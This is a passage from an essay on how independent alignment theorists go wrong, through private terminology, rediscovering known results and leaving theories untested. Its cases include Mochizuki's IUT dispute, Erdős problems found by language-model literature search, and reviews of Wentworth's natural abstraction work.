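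The commenters' defence works much less well for a private framework. Readers who are suspicious of "reward" can look at the training code, which is the same whatever people call the score, but for "integrity" in the invented example they have only the author's definitions. Once those definitions have become circular, there is no underlying process to learn about. The author is the only expert on the framework and is also the person least likely to notice the mistake.

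Checking an argument takes effort even when the terms are shared. Another commenter described listening to an argument while tracking both what the speaker probably meant by each loose word and what the listener would have meant by it. The commenter could hardly do this when tired, and suggested interrupting to ask for a concrete example instead. A reader of an essay with twenty unfamiliar terms would have to do this tracking for every term, and can't interrupt the writer to ask for an example.

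### An attempt to produce original agendas

New frameworks are useful in a field that is still looking for the right questions. In 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture tried to produce some by running Refine, an incubator for people who wanted to do conceptual research on alignment. Refine's founder, Adam Shimi, writes in *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) that it aimed to create more researchers with radically different agendas of their own, instead of training people to follow established approaches. Refine looked for resourceful people who thought in ways unusual for the field.

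Five people took part. By the end, two were pursuing their own research ideas, though these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored this as 0 out of 5 on the original target. The participants also wrote about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, and all said they would highly recommend the programme.

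Shimi blamed the selection of participants first. Refine had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that already supplied many alignment researchers, so the applicants were similar and there was no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. Shimi also thought that people who would work independently straight away needed to cope with the emotional and material difficulties, generate their own ideas, change their minds after mistakes, and want to start soon. Most participants did well on these, but each needed to improve on at least one.

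The other problem was the teaching. Looking back, Shimi would have started with a broad tour of existing research and spent more of the early sessions finding holes in the participants' picture of the alignment problem. Mentors would then have had less work translating the participants' ideas into a form relevant to alignment.

The outcomes of five people, with no comparison group, can't show how often such a programme would succeed, and Shimi judged them only weeks after it ended. Some participants may have dropped their stranger ideas because the many alignment researchers they talked to raised good objections, which would be a good result. Others may have dropped ideas that were merely unfamiliar, and we can't tell from the retrospective which happened more often. Shimi's proposed changes are more informative than the score, because a founder who wanted radically different agendas concluded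 that people needed more contact with existing work and more criticism at the start.

Shimi also came to doubt the goal of creating researchers with new directions. It leaves those researchers with the hard part, which is working out what would solve alignment, and a completely original agenda can be no help with that.

### Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller theory

Pure mathematics has a much longer dispute over a new vocabulary. It involves Shinichi Mochizuki, an eminent mathematician at Kyoto University's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences. In August 2012, after years of largely solitary work, he released four papers setting out inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT) and said that it proved the abc conjecture.

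The conjecture is about whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c. It says, roughly, that c is rarely much larger than the product of the primes that divide a, b or c, with each prime counted once. In 5 + 27 = 32, those primes are 2, 3 and 5. Their product is 30, so c is slightly larger, which is already unusual.

IUT compares copies of arithmetic that match for multiplication but not for addition. Squaring creates a simple mismatch of this kind, since (2 × 3)² equals 2² × 3², but (1 + 1)² is 4 while 1² + 1² is 2. Raising a number to the power N multiplies its logarithm by N. If someone could show that a certain logarithmic size h changes by at most C under this multiplication, then Nh ≤ h + C, so h is at most C/(N − 1). Such a bound on the right quantity would prove the abc conjecture if the error C were small enough.

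To carry this out, Mochizuki introduced Hodge theaters, log-shells, prime-strips, Theta-links and many other new objects. Project LANA (2026), an interim report by a group of mathematicians trying to check the theory, says that the papers were extremely hard to verify because they were long, used so many original terms and depended on Mochizuki's earlier work. Joshi (2024), who builds on the theory and says he has completed its proof of the abc conjecture, calls the original papers "quite opaque and labyrinthine".

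In March 2018 the mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They concluded that it fails near the end, between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. The difficulty resembles comparing lengths measured with two rulers. You can always make the rulers match by stretching one, but the comparison means nothing unless you know how their units are related. Scholze and Stix argued that a consistent choice of units would introduce a factor so large that the final inequality became useless. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified the theory by treating as identical objects that it has to keep distinct.

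The institute's own journal published the papers in 2021 after a long refereeing process, but the dispute continued. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) argues that Scholze and Stix found a real problem, because Mochizuki had not clearly proved that many different versions of a key structure exist, but were wrong to argue that such versions cannot exist. Joshi offers a precise definition of the structure in more standard terms, but other mathematicians have criticised his reformulation too.

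Project LANA set out to examine the disputed step using Lean, a language in which a computer can check every line of a proof. Hoshi is one of its five core members. The group held its first intensive meeting in February 2025 and needed about a year of such meetings to turn the dispute into a precise mathematical question. Mochizuki's argument requires two different constructions to agree once certain ambiguities are allowed for, and the group has no proof that they do.

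LANA's July 2026 report doesn't fully support either side. LANA agrees with Scholze and Stix that their diagram of the argument doesn't work and that repairing it would ruin the inequality. But it thinks Mochizuki's strategy doesn't have to use that diagram, and it calls the agreement he needs "not manifestly false". The Columbia mathematical physicist Peter Woit gives a harsher reading in his blog post *Various and Sundry* (2026), which he describes as a non-expert opinion. He says the group found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had pointed in 2018, so the journal had published an incomplete proof. A commenter objected that LANA's account of the problem differs from Scholze and Stix's.

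The LANA report also contains a real example of a problem the symbol test can find. Mochizuki explains the disputed step by saying that certain prime-strips are "linked". LANA's simplified prime-strips all have the same structure, so if having the same structure is enough to link two of them, then all of them are linked, and calling two of them linked gives no information. Mochizuki may mean something stronger, so LANA asks for a more precise definition rather than concluding that his idea is empty.

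Mochizuki's explanation of why so few people follow his theory also describes the problem with large private vocabularies well. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), he says the logic is simple, but readers won't study the papers seriously without some confidence that the theory is right, and they can't gain that confidence without studying the papers. An author would face this vicious cycle whether the theory was right or wrong. He hopes Lean will break it by recording the argument in a form nobody can misinterpret. By April 2026, his group had skeletal code for the last part of the argument. LANA welcomed this but says the code still has many black boxes and is not a complete formal proof.

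Fourteen years after the papers appeared, mathematicians still can't tell whether the proof has a hole or its readers have missed something. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) says that the group is suspending judgment on this question. Any critic of a private framework will find it hard to tell whether a step is missing or they just don't understand it. The author, in turn, can mistake a correct objection for another misunderstanding.

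IUT only partly fits the definition of a private framework, because a small group of mathematicians uses its terms and the theory builds on established geometry. It fits best in lacking a translation. LANA knew of no reasonably precise technical survey of readable length before it wrote its own. Mochizuki also wasn't an independent researcher. He had colleagues and referees, but they didn't settle whether his proof was correct. His reputation and the fame of the conjecture also attracted readers that an unknown author would probably never get. Scholze and Stix travelled to Kyoto, a donor offered a million dollars in 2023 for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential flaw, and more than ten people joined LANA.

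Length and difficulty alone no longer prevent a computer from formalizing a proof. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post by a mathematician who had been working on the same task, reports that an Anthropic model formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. This took 11 days, according to Udinmwen's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026). The model followed a 1995 exposition of the proof by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. Taylor had worked on the original proof with Andrew Wiles, but Darmon and Diamond had not, so people besides the original authors had already understood the argument well enough to help rewrite it.

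An AI model could attempt the disputed step of IUT too, and a complete Lean proof of the abc conjecture would show that the conjecture is true. A failed attempt would show much less, because Lean only checks whether a conclusion follows from the definitions in the code. Someone still has to judge whether those definitions are the ones the author meant. If only the author can do that, the author can reject any unfavourable result as a bad translation.

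## Rediscovering known results

Researchers who think in terms they invented themselves have trouble finding other people's work, because they usually need to search for the words those people used. This makes them more likely to rediscover known results. Rediscovery can be harmless, but it can also mean years spent on something impossible.

Rediscovery can be a good way to learn. Somebody who works out a known theorem in a few days will often understand it better than somebody who only read it, and can safely build on it because it is true. But eight months is too long to spend on this. Mathematicians with good colleagues lose time this way too. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), Mehtaab Sawhney recalls thinking about one of Paul Erdős's problems as a graduate student and recommending it to other students as a beautiful one. A 1976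 paper had already solved it, but its title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", didn't identify which of Erdős's thousands of problems it was about.

The worst result to overlook is a proof that an idea can't work. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a conjecture of Erdős that Marshall Hall had disproved with an example he gave in passing in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem.

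### Missing a known refutation

An alignment researcher might want a checker that can tell from any program's code whether the program will ever send a message to the internet, but no checker can do this correctly for every program. If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite, sending a message if the checker answers "never" and otherwise sending nothing. Either answer would be wrong. The argument goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936, and most computer science graduates would recognise it.

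Not knowing that a goal has been proven impossible can be worse than spending months rediscovering a known theorem, which at least produces a true result. For example, a self-taught researcher may not know the proof that no checker can be right about every program. They may build a checker that handles most programs, find a program it gets wrong, fix the checker, and then find another. Each fix feels like progress, and no single failure shows that the goal is impossible. Meanwhile, the researcher writes plans that assume a working checker, and they all fail because that assumption is false.

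Knowing the impossibility result also helps a researcher choose a better goal. Turing's argument rules out only a checker that must give a correct answer for every program. It allows one that sometimes answers "don't know", or one that accepts only programs written in a restricted way.

### Why searches miss old results

Tai (1994), in *A mathematical model for the determination of total area under glucose tolerance*, offered diabetes researchers a way to calculate the area under a curve. Clinics measure a patient's blood sugar at intervals after a dose of glucose, and the area under the resulting curve summarises the response. Tai divided this area into rectangles and triangles and added up their areas. This method is the trapezoidal rule, which is in calculus textbooks and which Babylonian astronomers used more than 2,000 years ago.

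Suppose the readings, taken every 30 minutes, are 90, 150, 130, 110 and 100 milligrams per decilitre. In each interval, the rectangle is as high as the lower reading, and the triangle covers the difference between the two readings. The trapezoidal rule multiplies their average by 30 minutes.

| Minutes | Readings | Rectangle + triangle | Average reading × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 90, 150 | 2,700 + 900 = 3,600 | 120 × 30 = 3,600 |
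| 30–60 | 150, 130 | 3,900 + 300 = 4,200 | 140 × 30 = 4,200 |
| 60–90 | 130, 110 | 3,300 + 300 = 3,600 | 120 × 30 = 3,600 |
| 90–120 | 110, 100 | 3,000 + 150 = 3,150 | 105 × 30 = 3,150 |
| Total | | 14,550 | 14,550 |

The two methods always give the same result. If the lower reading is a, the higher is b and the interval is w, then wa + ½w(b − a) = ½w(a + b).

In reply to critical letters, Tai said she had derived the method independently in 1981, during a session with her statistical adviser. Colleagues were already using it under the name "Tai's formula" and wanted a paper to cite. Her adviser, several colleagues, the referees and the journal's editors all had a chance to object before publication, and apparently none did. Colleagues from the author's own field are a weak check on rediscovery.

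Tai's answer was correct, so the rediscovery did little damage. But she missed the formula in calculus textbooks for the trapezoidal rule's error, which shows that halving the time between readings cuts the error to about a quarter on a smooth curve. Her critics complained that she had treated a count of graph-paper squares as the true area.

Somebody searching for "metabolic curves" would have had to guess that the useful phrase was "numerical integration". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that molecular biologists, doctors and chemists may describe the same concept differently, and that one word can mean unrelated things in different fields. Experts have this trouble too. Erdős once asked whether a certain integral involving an entire function is always finite along some path to infinity. Bubeck and colleagues explain that a 1984 paper had settled a more general question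 about subharmonic functions without mentioning Erdős or his problem. To find it, a searcher would first have to realize that the logarithm of an entire function's absolute value is subharmonic.

Researchers also repeat each other's work because the same ideas seem obvious to them. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth quotes Adam Shimi, the founder of Refine, as saying that most people who look for an untried direction end up in "the most obvious direction which everyone else has tried". An obvious idea can look untried if the people who abandoned it never wrote about it. Wentworth recommends using knowledge that others in alignment lack. This makes researchers less likely to repeat alignment work, but those who borrow from a field they only half know may repeat that field's work instead, as Tai did with calculus.

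### Did interpretability researchers repeat earlier work?

In 2023 Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued that safety-minded interpretability researchers had renamed or repeated much existing work. Casper made the case in the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a series of blog posts discussed on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023). Casper had often heard people in this community advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much, and thought this advice was likely to create blind spots.

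Safety researchers used "polysemantic" for neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and "superposition" for the packing of many concepts into fewer neurons. Casper pointed out that other machine learning researchers had studied a similar problem since at least 2012 under the name "entanglement", and that a 2016 paper on words with several meanings had used the terms "polysemous" and "superposition". Casper also thought that contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method for detecting when a model is being dishonest, was a form of an older technique called probing, and that its inventors had not engaged with the research on probing.

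Two of Casper's other examples matter more because they involve known difficulties. Explaining a network by writing down the algorithm it runs is much like program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, and researchers in that field already knew that their methods did badly on large problems. The other difficulty arises when people explain a network by removing parts until only those needed for a task remain. In 2020, researchers had got networks with random weights to perform a task just by deleting the weights that harmed performance. So part of a network may do a task in isolation without doing it in the full network.

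Readers disputed how much of this was repetition. One found the link to program synthesis plausible but thought "reinventing" was far too strong. Another said that researchers work on the same topic much more often than they do the same technical work, and asked for cases where a researcher had claimed a result as new when a particular earlier paper contained it. That request is fair, and most of Casper's examples don't clearly meet it.

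A missing citation doesn't prove that researchers were unaware of earlier work. One commenter suggested that causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a network, might repeat work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. One of the method's developers replied that they knew that work well and thought theirs was importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. Casper also accepted that the researchers who wrote about polysemantic neurons seemed to know of the entanglement literature, so their fault, if any, was citing it poorly and introducing a confusing new name.

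Another exchange concerned finite factored sets, a mathematical approach to causality from agent foundations. One commenter thought it was reinventing causal representation learning, which studies how to find the right causal variables. When a second reader asked where the older literature already contained it, the commenter replied that the two were distinct approaches to the same question, but still doubted that people who ignored hundreds of other researchers on that question would add much to it. A later review similarly complained that Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda had engaged little with existing work.

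The history of polysemantic neurons partly supports both sides. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the idea to neuroscience in the 1960s and to machine learning academics in the early 1980s, but adds that most of the early discussion was conceptual. The modern discussion added evidence from looking inside real networks. The groups have also had more contact since 2023, and Casper and Geiger both co-wrote *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025).

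### The case for starting afresh

One of Casper's critics called reinvention, and even starting from scratch, a valuable part of scholarship. One argument for this is that a conclusion is more likely to be right when two people reach it independently. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of making a mistake, and two mistakes produce the same wrong answer one time in five. If their answers match, the chance that they are right rises from 90% to about 99.8%.

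When two researchers reach the same result, their agreement is weaker evidence that it is correct if their mistakes aren't independent. If half of each person's risk of error comes from a shared assumption that leads both to the same wrong answer, a match raises the chance that the result is correct only to about 94%. Two alignment theorists who learned the subject from the same forum may well share such an assumption.

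A fresh derivation can also reveal more than the original. The statistician Nikita Zhivotovskiy and colleagues had proved that a small set of points can approximate every point in a convex set to within a constant factor on each coordinate. Bubeck and colleagues describe how GPT-5 connected this to a paper from 2000 on choosing between options with several competing objectives. The older method could make the approximation arbitrarily fine, but it needed more points as the range of the values grew. Zhivotovskiy's group then extended their own theorem to fine approximations of convex sets, with a number of points that doesn't depend on the range. They could do this because they had a different proof, but they probably would not have thought of it without finding the older work.

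### What language models have changed

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. The model had found old papers containing the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on his site means only that he hasn't seen a paper with a solution, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Weil later deleted his post, as Olson (2025) reports in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*.

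Finding those papers was a real advance for anyone worried about rediscovery. Sawhney and a colleague, Mark Sellke, had given GPT-5 a link to each problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to look for a solution even though the site listed the problem as open. One solution was in one of the roughly 700 works citing a 100-page paper, and the model found it on the first attempt. It also found the 1984 paper on subharmonic functions. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved, mostly by searching the literature.

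Language models can also lead researchers to rediscover known results. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, posted what he and a friend believed was the first solution to an open Erdős problem by a language model alone. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto, who had made this mistake twice, asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

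Feng and colleagues ran a research agent built on Google's Gemini on 700 problems that the site listed as open. Mathematicians judged that 13 of its answers correctly addressed the intended question, but eight of those problems already had solutions in the literature. The agent had found the existing solution in five of the eight cases and worked out its own in the other three. The team spent longest checking whether solutions already existed and whether they answered the right question. During these checks, the number of answers that seemed new fell from nine to five. A proof checker such as Lean can't detect rediscoveries, because it accepts a valid proof whether or not somebody has already published it.

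The team also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without naming the source. Bubeck and colleagues describe a likely case in which two computer scientists asked GPT-5 about a problem on error-correcting codes. After several wrong arguments, it gave an elegant proof. The scientists later learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. When someone asked the model in a new conversation whether it knew anything about the question, it cited Alon's paper. Asking for a source separately from asking for a proof is therefore worthwhile.

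AI models have since solved problems that really were open, such as Erdős's unit distance problem in May 2026, so a result from a model may well be new, but checking that it is new remains difficult. In *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026) asked three research mathematicians to describe theorems from memory in ordinary language, producing 111 queries. ChatGPT 5.2 with web search listed the right theorem among its first 20 results for 19.8% of the queries, and Gemini 3 Pro did so for 27.0%. A search tool the team built for this purpose, which matches queries to plain-language summaries of theorems, did so for 45.0%.

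The test was strict because it counted a correct theorem with the wrong reference number as a miss, and stronger models are now available. But the mathematicians knew their field's vocabulary, and a self-taught researcher's description might be harder to match to a known result.

With success rates like these, an unsuccessful search is only weak evidence that a result is new. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a result is already known, and uses a tool that finds known results 45% of the time. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 35%.

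*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends searching in rounds, using terms and names from the first papers in the next search, and looking for evidence against one's current view. In one example from *PaperAsk* (2025), a test of how well models find and read papers, a model judged papers from search snippets, then corrected itself when told to check their contents. An alignment theorist should therefore describe the problem without private terms, ask whether anyone has shown that the approach can't work, and read the papers the search finds.

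## Theory that is never tested

A new idea can be consistent with every earlier paper and still be false, so a theorist has to test it. Alignment theorists sometimes go years without doing so, usually because they keep finding sensible reasons to put the test off. Meanwhile, they build later work on the part of the theory they haven't tested.

### What can count as a test

Many alignment theories are about AI systems that don't exist yet, so experiments are only one way to test them. In *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)*, Chan (2023) counts two things as contact with reality: running an experiment that checks a belief, and making an idea precise enough to prove new, non-trivial theorems about it. Writing code or inventing a formalism isn't enough unless it gives the researcher concrete feedback. Chan passes on a remark by Michael Dennis that until this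 point researchers can correct their theory but can't use it to correct themselves.

An experiment tests a theory only if some possible result would count against the theory. Suppose a theorist believes that a certain kind of training makes models honest, and a colleague finds that small models trained this way still lie half the time. If the theorist responds that small models were never relevant, the experiment didn't test the theory. It helps to write down the prediction beforehand, along with what would settle it, as Soares did with his forecasts before the 2016 reviews of MIRI.

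Trying to prove a conclusion tests whether it follows from its assumptions, and a failed attempt often shows which assumption was missing. A single counterexample can refute a general claim, so critics can test a proposal by looking for one.

Soares used a concrete example to test one of Wentworth's claims. Wentworth had argued that a market is a better model of intelligence than a single agent is, partly because markets can pass up a sure gain. Soares reduced this to two traders, Alice and Bob. Somebody offers them a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. The next deal gives Alice $3 and costs Bob $1, and Bob refuses. If they had accepted both, each would be $2 richer. Soares pointed out that capable traders would accept both deals or agree in advance to share the gains. He had failed to get this point across in general terms, but Wentworth seemed to change his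 mind during the conversation. Most of the effort went into turning the abstract claim into an example, and Soares thought too few people in alignment did this.

### How testing gets postponed

Chan gives three reasons why new researchers put off testing, and illustrates them with his own mistakes. One reason is that these researchers think good ideas are rarer than they really are, so they keep polishing the one they have. In late 2016 and early 2017, Chan spent a month on neural networks that processed sentences as branching trees, mostly fixing details of the code. He thinks he would have learned much sooner that the idea was wrong if he had tested it on a few small artificial tasks.

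New researchers also trust published methods too readily. Chan spent several months on a project that relied on Bayesian neural networks, which are supposed to estimate their own uncertainty. Impressive papers had reported good results with them. A few months after the project failed, an engineer at the same research centre found that many of these methods, including the one Chan had used, often couldn't approximate simple distributions in four dimensions.

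Chan thinks theories go untested mainly because testing is tedious and discussing ideas is fun. He once delayed a project's experiments for a month and a half because he dreaded the fiddly parts. His remedies are to test whatever is most likely to sink the project first, to use the simplest example that could show the idea working, and to fake any difficult component whose success isn't in doubt. For example, someone studying a way for language models to debate each other could begin with people in place of the models. Chan found good collaborators the most helpful, because other people think of obvious tests for an idea more easily than its author does.

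An early test can save time even if it misses most bad ideas. As a rough example, suppose an idea has a 30% chance of working and would take six months to develop, while a crude test takes two weeks and never rejects a good idea. If the test catches every bad idea, testing first takes 2.3 months on average instead of six. If it catches half of them, the average is 4.4 months. The test stops saving time if it catches fewer than about 12% of them, so a researcher who skips a test because it would reveal almost nothing may be right.

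### A year of research at MIRI

In theoretical work, it can be hard to find anything to test. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is a dialogue about a small team that Kwa joined at MIRI in September 2022. The members were mostly new to research, and Soares mentored them loosely, talking with them for about four hours a day, one week in six. They first studied how alignment might break down as AI systems become much more capable, then moved on to the nature of goal-directed thinking.

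Kwa says that for most of the year, the team would examine a problem, decide that it was intractable or wasn't what they really wanted, and abandon it after a few days or months. Kwa thought they learned very little from this, and blamed a lack of concrete problems for "a severe lack of feedback loops". Researchers usually learn much more about an idea from a failed experiment than from dropping it because nobody can see how to proceed.

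Late in the project, the team talked to an outside researcher, who pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left sooner if the conversation had happened sooner. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for the team to expect easy discoveries. Any experienced outsider could have raised this at the start, but the team was cautious about discussing its ideas because it worried that sharing them might help AI companies build more capable systems. Kwa came to think the team had been too cautious.

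Kwa's teammates partly disagreed. Jeremy Gillen found it odd to complain about a lack of concrete problems, since turning vague confusions into concrete problems was a large part of the skill they were there to learn. Gillen described starting with a simple model of an agent that could improve its beliefs without changing what its goal meant. A teammate tested the model by counterexample, without a computer, by noticing that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. Trying to fix that led Gillen to the problem of how an agent should model its own future planning, which earlier MIRI papers had addressed. Gillen still called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment, but reported learning more in those six months than in any other part of life.

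The team's members had an employer, a mentor and each other, so they weren't independent researchers, but they still lacked feedback. A lone theorist working on the same questions would have had no teammate to notice that the agent couldn't gather evidence.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions is the best-documented case of an independent researcher who set out to test a theory but mostly developed it instead. An abstraction here is a summary that leaves out most of the detail. For example, engineers can ignore nearly all the detail of how electrons move in a computer chip and track the voltages at certain points. For many purposes they can ignore the exact voltages too, and treat the chip as a circuit that performs logical operations.

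Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) claims that, for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system is enough to predict its effects on distant things. It also claims that a wide variety of minds, including people and neural networks, will learn approximately the same summaries. If so, an AI system would share many of people's concepts, and researchers might be able to find its concept of something people want and direct the AI towards it.

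A turning gear shows why some summaries might be natural. You can work out how fast it is turning from any small patch, using the average speed of the atoms there and the patch's distance from the axle. Thousands of patches carry the same information, so anyone who looks at the gear can pick it up. But you can't work out the exact motion of one atom from a distant patch. Wentworth therefore proposed that natural abstractions consist of redundant information, which many parts of a system carry.

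In April 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Wentworth $35,000 to develop tools for testing the hypothesis. Four of the fund's six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one scored it lower and one didn't score it, according to the fund's *May 2021* report (2021). Evan Hubinger, who explained the decision, found the hypothesis very exciting. But he wrote that he would have supported the grant even if he hadn't, because researchers who have done good work deserve "a sort of tenure". So the high scores weren't necessarily based only on confidence in a particular experiment. In the same report, a manager discussing another grantee warned that long-term independent research generally lacks feedback and can lose touch with a field's concerns.

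### How a plan for experiments turned into theory

Wentworth planned to build a tool that could find the abstractions in any system, then use it to check whether different neural networks learn the same abstractions and whether people use them too. He sensibly gave himself six months before stopping to re-evaluate, according to his project update, also called *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*.

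The obvious way to build the tool requires far too large a calculation. If each patch of a wooden chair can be in ten states, a table of probabilities for 20 patches needs 10²⁰ entries. Wentworth needed a more compact way to represent abstractions. He tried linear approximations, which didn't work, and then proved what he called the Telephone theorem.

The theorem is about information passing along a chain, as in the children's game of telephone. Suppose the message is a single 0 or 1, and each person mishears it 1% of the time. The tenth person has it right about 91% of the time, the hundredth about 57%, and the five-hundredth barely more than 50%. Mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, can't increase from one link to the next and can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Wentworth concluded that in the long run a chain either preserves a piece of information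 perfectly or loses it completely. That helps with the tool, because looking for quantities that stay the same is easier than calculating a huge table of probabilities.

More theory followed, and each piece addressed a real obstacle to the experiments. Jenner, Lang and Chan note in *Natural Abstractions* (2023) that in April, September and December 2021, Wentworth seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. In 2022 he ran some simple checks on small networks trained on handwritten digits, and reported that one attempt to calculate abstractions had worked quite well. That year he also wrote that theory was going faster than he had expected and practice slightly slower. He recognised that this could mean the theory was losing touch with reality, but thought the gap was still too small to worry about.

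### Two reviews in 2023

Jenner, Lang and Chan talked to Wentworth, wrote out full proofs of two of his theorems and showed him a draft of their review. They thought he had made significant conceptual progress and that somebody should be working on abstractions. But they found no major experiment on a hypothesis that he considered mainly empirical, more than three years after the work began and almost two years after he announced the testing project.

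They also disputed Wentworth's claim that the existence of small summaries at a distance was "basically proven". He had noted that he hadn't yet dealt with the summaries' size, but their small size was the main point of the claim, and the theorems don't address it. If everyone in the telephone game hears perfectly and the message is a million digits long, the Telephone theorem still holds, but the summary that reaches the far end is as long as the original message.

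Another failed proof was Wentworth's attempt to show that once you know a system's natural abstractions, the remaining details follow a family of simple, well-understood probability distributions. He mentioned a proof publicly in 2022, before anyone else had checked a full version. To his credit, he later told the reviewers that it was wrong and that he thought there was an 80% chance the whole statement was false.

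The theorems were also about infinite distances, but people use abstractions at ordinary ones. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing nearby, even though it doesn't matter to someone in another galaxy. Similarly, the tenth person in a game of telephone has a very useful message, even though the message is lost in the infinite limit that the theorem describes.

Jenner and colleagues also showed that what the definition counts as redundant information depends on how you describe a system. For example, if two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero, and you describe them by their positions, each position tells you which side the other particle is on, so there is redundant information. If you instead describe them by their midpoint and the distance between them, as physicists also do, the redundancy disappears.

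They criticized Wentworth's research method as well as his results. They said he ran few experiments and relied on intuition and examples where he could have made precise claims, so a critic might have to refute several versions of each claim. They also said he engaged little with existing research, although machine learning researchers had already tested whether different networks learn the same things, with mixed results. Networks often develop similar internal features, but in one study, which Chan co-wrote, networks with the same design and the same order of training data learned different representations.

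The reviewers accepted in principle the possible defence that one person can produce the ideas while others formalise and test them. But they pointed out that two of the theorems had been public for about a year and a half before they themselves wrote out the first full proofs. Wentworth had said he hoped a mathematician would clean up another result, but nobody had done so.

Soares published a rougher review the same month. He had been interested in a similar theory and had questioned Wentworth about it throughout a delayed journey of about 36 hours. He thought Wentworth's intuitions were good but the technical results were oversold. One theorem worked only for infinitely many variables, and Soares couldn't derive anything useful from it about a finite number. He complained that it therefore didn't help explain the concept of a window, because there are only finitely many windows. He thought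 somebody could plausibly repair the theorem.

### Wentworth's replies

Wentworth answered the longer review point by point, and agreed with a good deal of it.

| Criticism | Wentworth's reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The theorems ignore how a mind stores information | He agreed, and was mainly working on this | Agreement |
| The definitions depend on how you divide up a system | Physics is local, so nearby things belong together and there is a strongly preferred division | A reviewer remained doubtful |
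| The theorems are about infinite limits | He agreed, and had kept his proofs rough until he knew the right finite version | He added that the finite case had been harder than he expected |
| The claim about small summaries was not "basically proven" | He had been overexcited and had claimed too much | Conceded |
| The work lacks precision | Researchers should add formality only when it is the right formality | Partly conceded |
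| There are no major experiments | He had run simple checks, and ran experiments when they would help him find the right answer | Unresolved |
| There is little engagement with existing research | He did not address this in the exchange | Unresolved |

Wentworth's main defence was that he put finding the truth ahead of making his work defensible. In his view, academics are rewarded for work that critics can't attack, so they add arbitrary assumptions to complete a proof or choose experiments with safe results. He believed this would waste the time of someone who doesn't yet have the right concepts. He also thought it was hard to know what an experiment on a half-finished theory was measuring.

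The reviewer who answered Wentworth agreed with him about academia, and admitted doing some work in past papers only to make them defensible. But the reviewer thought the most useful level of precision for finding the truth was higher than Wentworth did, and warned of people who think constantly about important problems and never get a usable result.

Wentworth's concession about small summaries supports the reviewer. He explained that, from his experience of physics, he had been assuming that perfectly preserved information must be small. The mistake was in his own thinking as well as his published writing, so stating the claim precisely would probably have shown him the gap. His defence works better for details that he expected to discard. There was little point in perfecting a proof about infinite systems if the theory was going to need a different one for finite systems.

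Both reviews came from people who wanted this kind of theory to succeed. Most of their objections were mathematical, and noticing that the theorems didn't cover finite cases didn't require an advanced AI system. One of the longer review's authors later stood by the criticisms but regretted that the review hadn't said clearly enough that the main disagreement was with Wentworth's writing, which was far more optimistic than they thought the results justified.

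### What would count against the hypothesis?

In November 2024 a participant in an agent foundations fellowship asked what evidence would refute the hypothesis, and described a small game to make the question concrete. Two programs play on a six-by-six board, and each can turn squares black or white. One scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores points for a white rim and a black centre. If both programs must be short, the first will use the concept "top half" and the second will use "rim", although they see the same board.

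A defender can answer that the two programs have different goals, or attribute a mismatch to different senses, surroundings or amounts of memory. Each explanation may be reasonable, but if every difference between two minds excuses a mismatch, the hypothesis covers only identical minds and is trivially true. The participant noticed that people readily agreed that many systems don't share abstractions, and then didn't treat this as evidence against the hypothesis.

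Some replies made the hypothesis more specific. One commenter suggested putting both programs on the same board, where each would have to predict the other and so would need both sets of concepts. Wentworth said that weaker systems may use only some of the natural abstractions, but that the abstractions should be distinct and countable instead of blending into each other.

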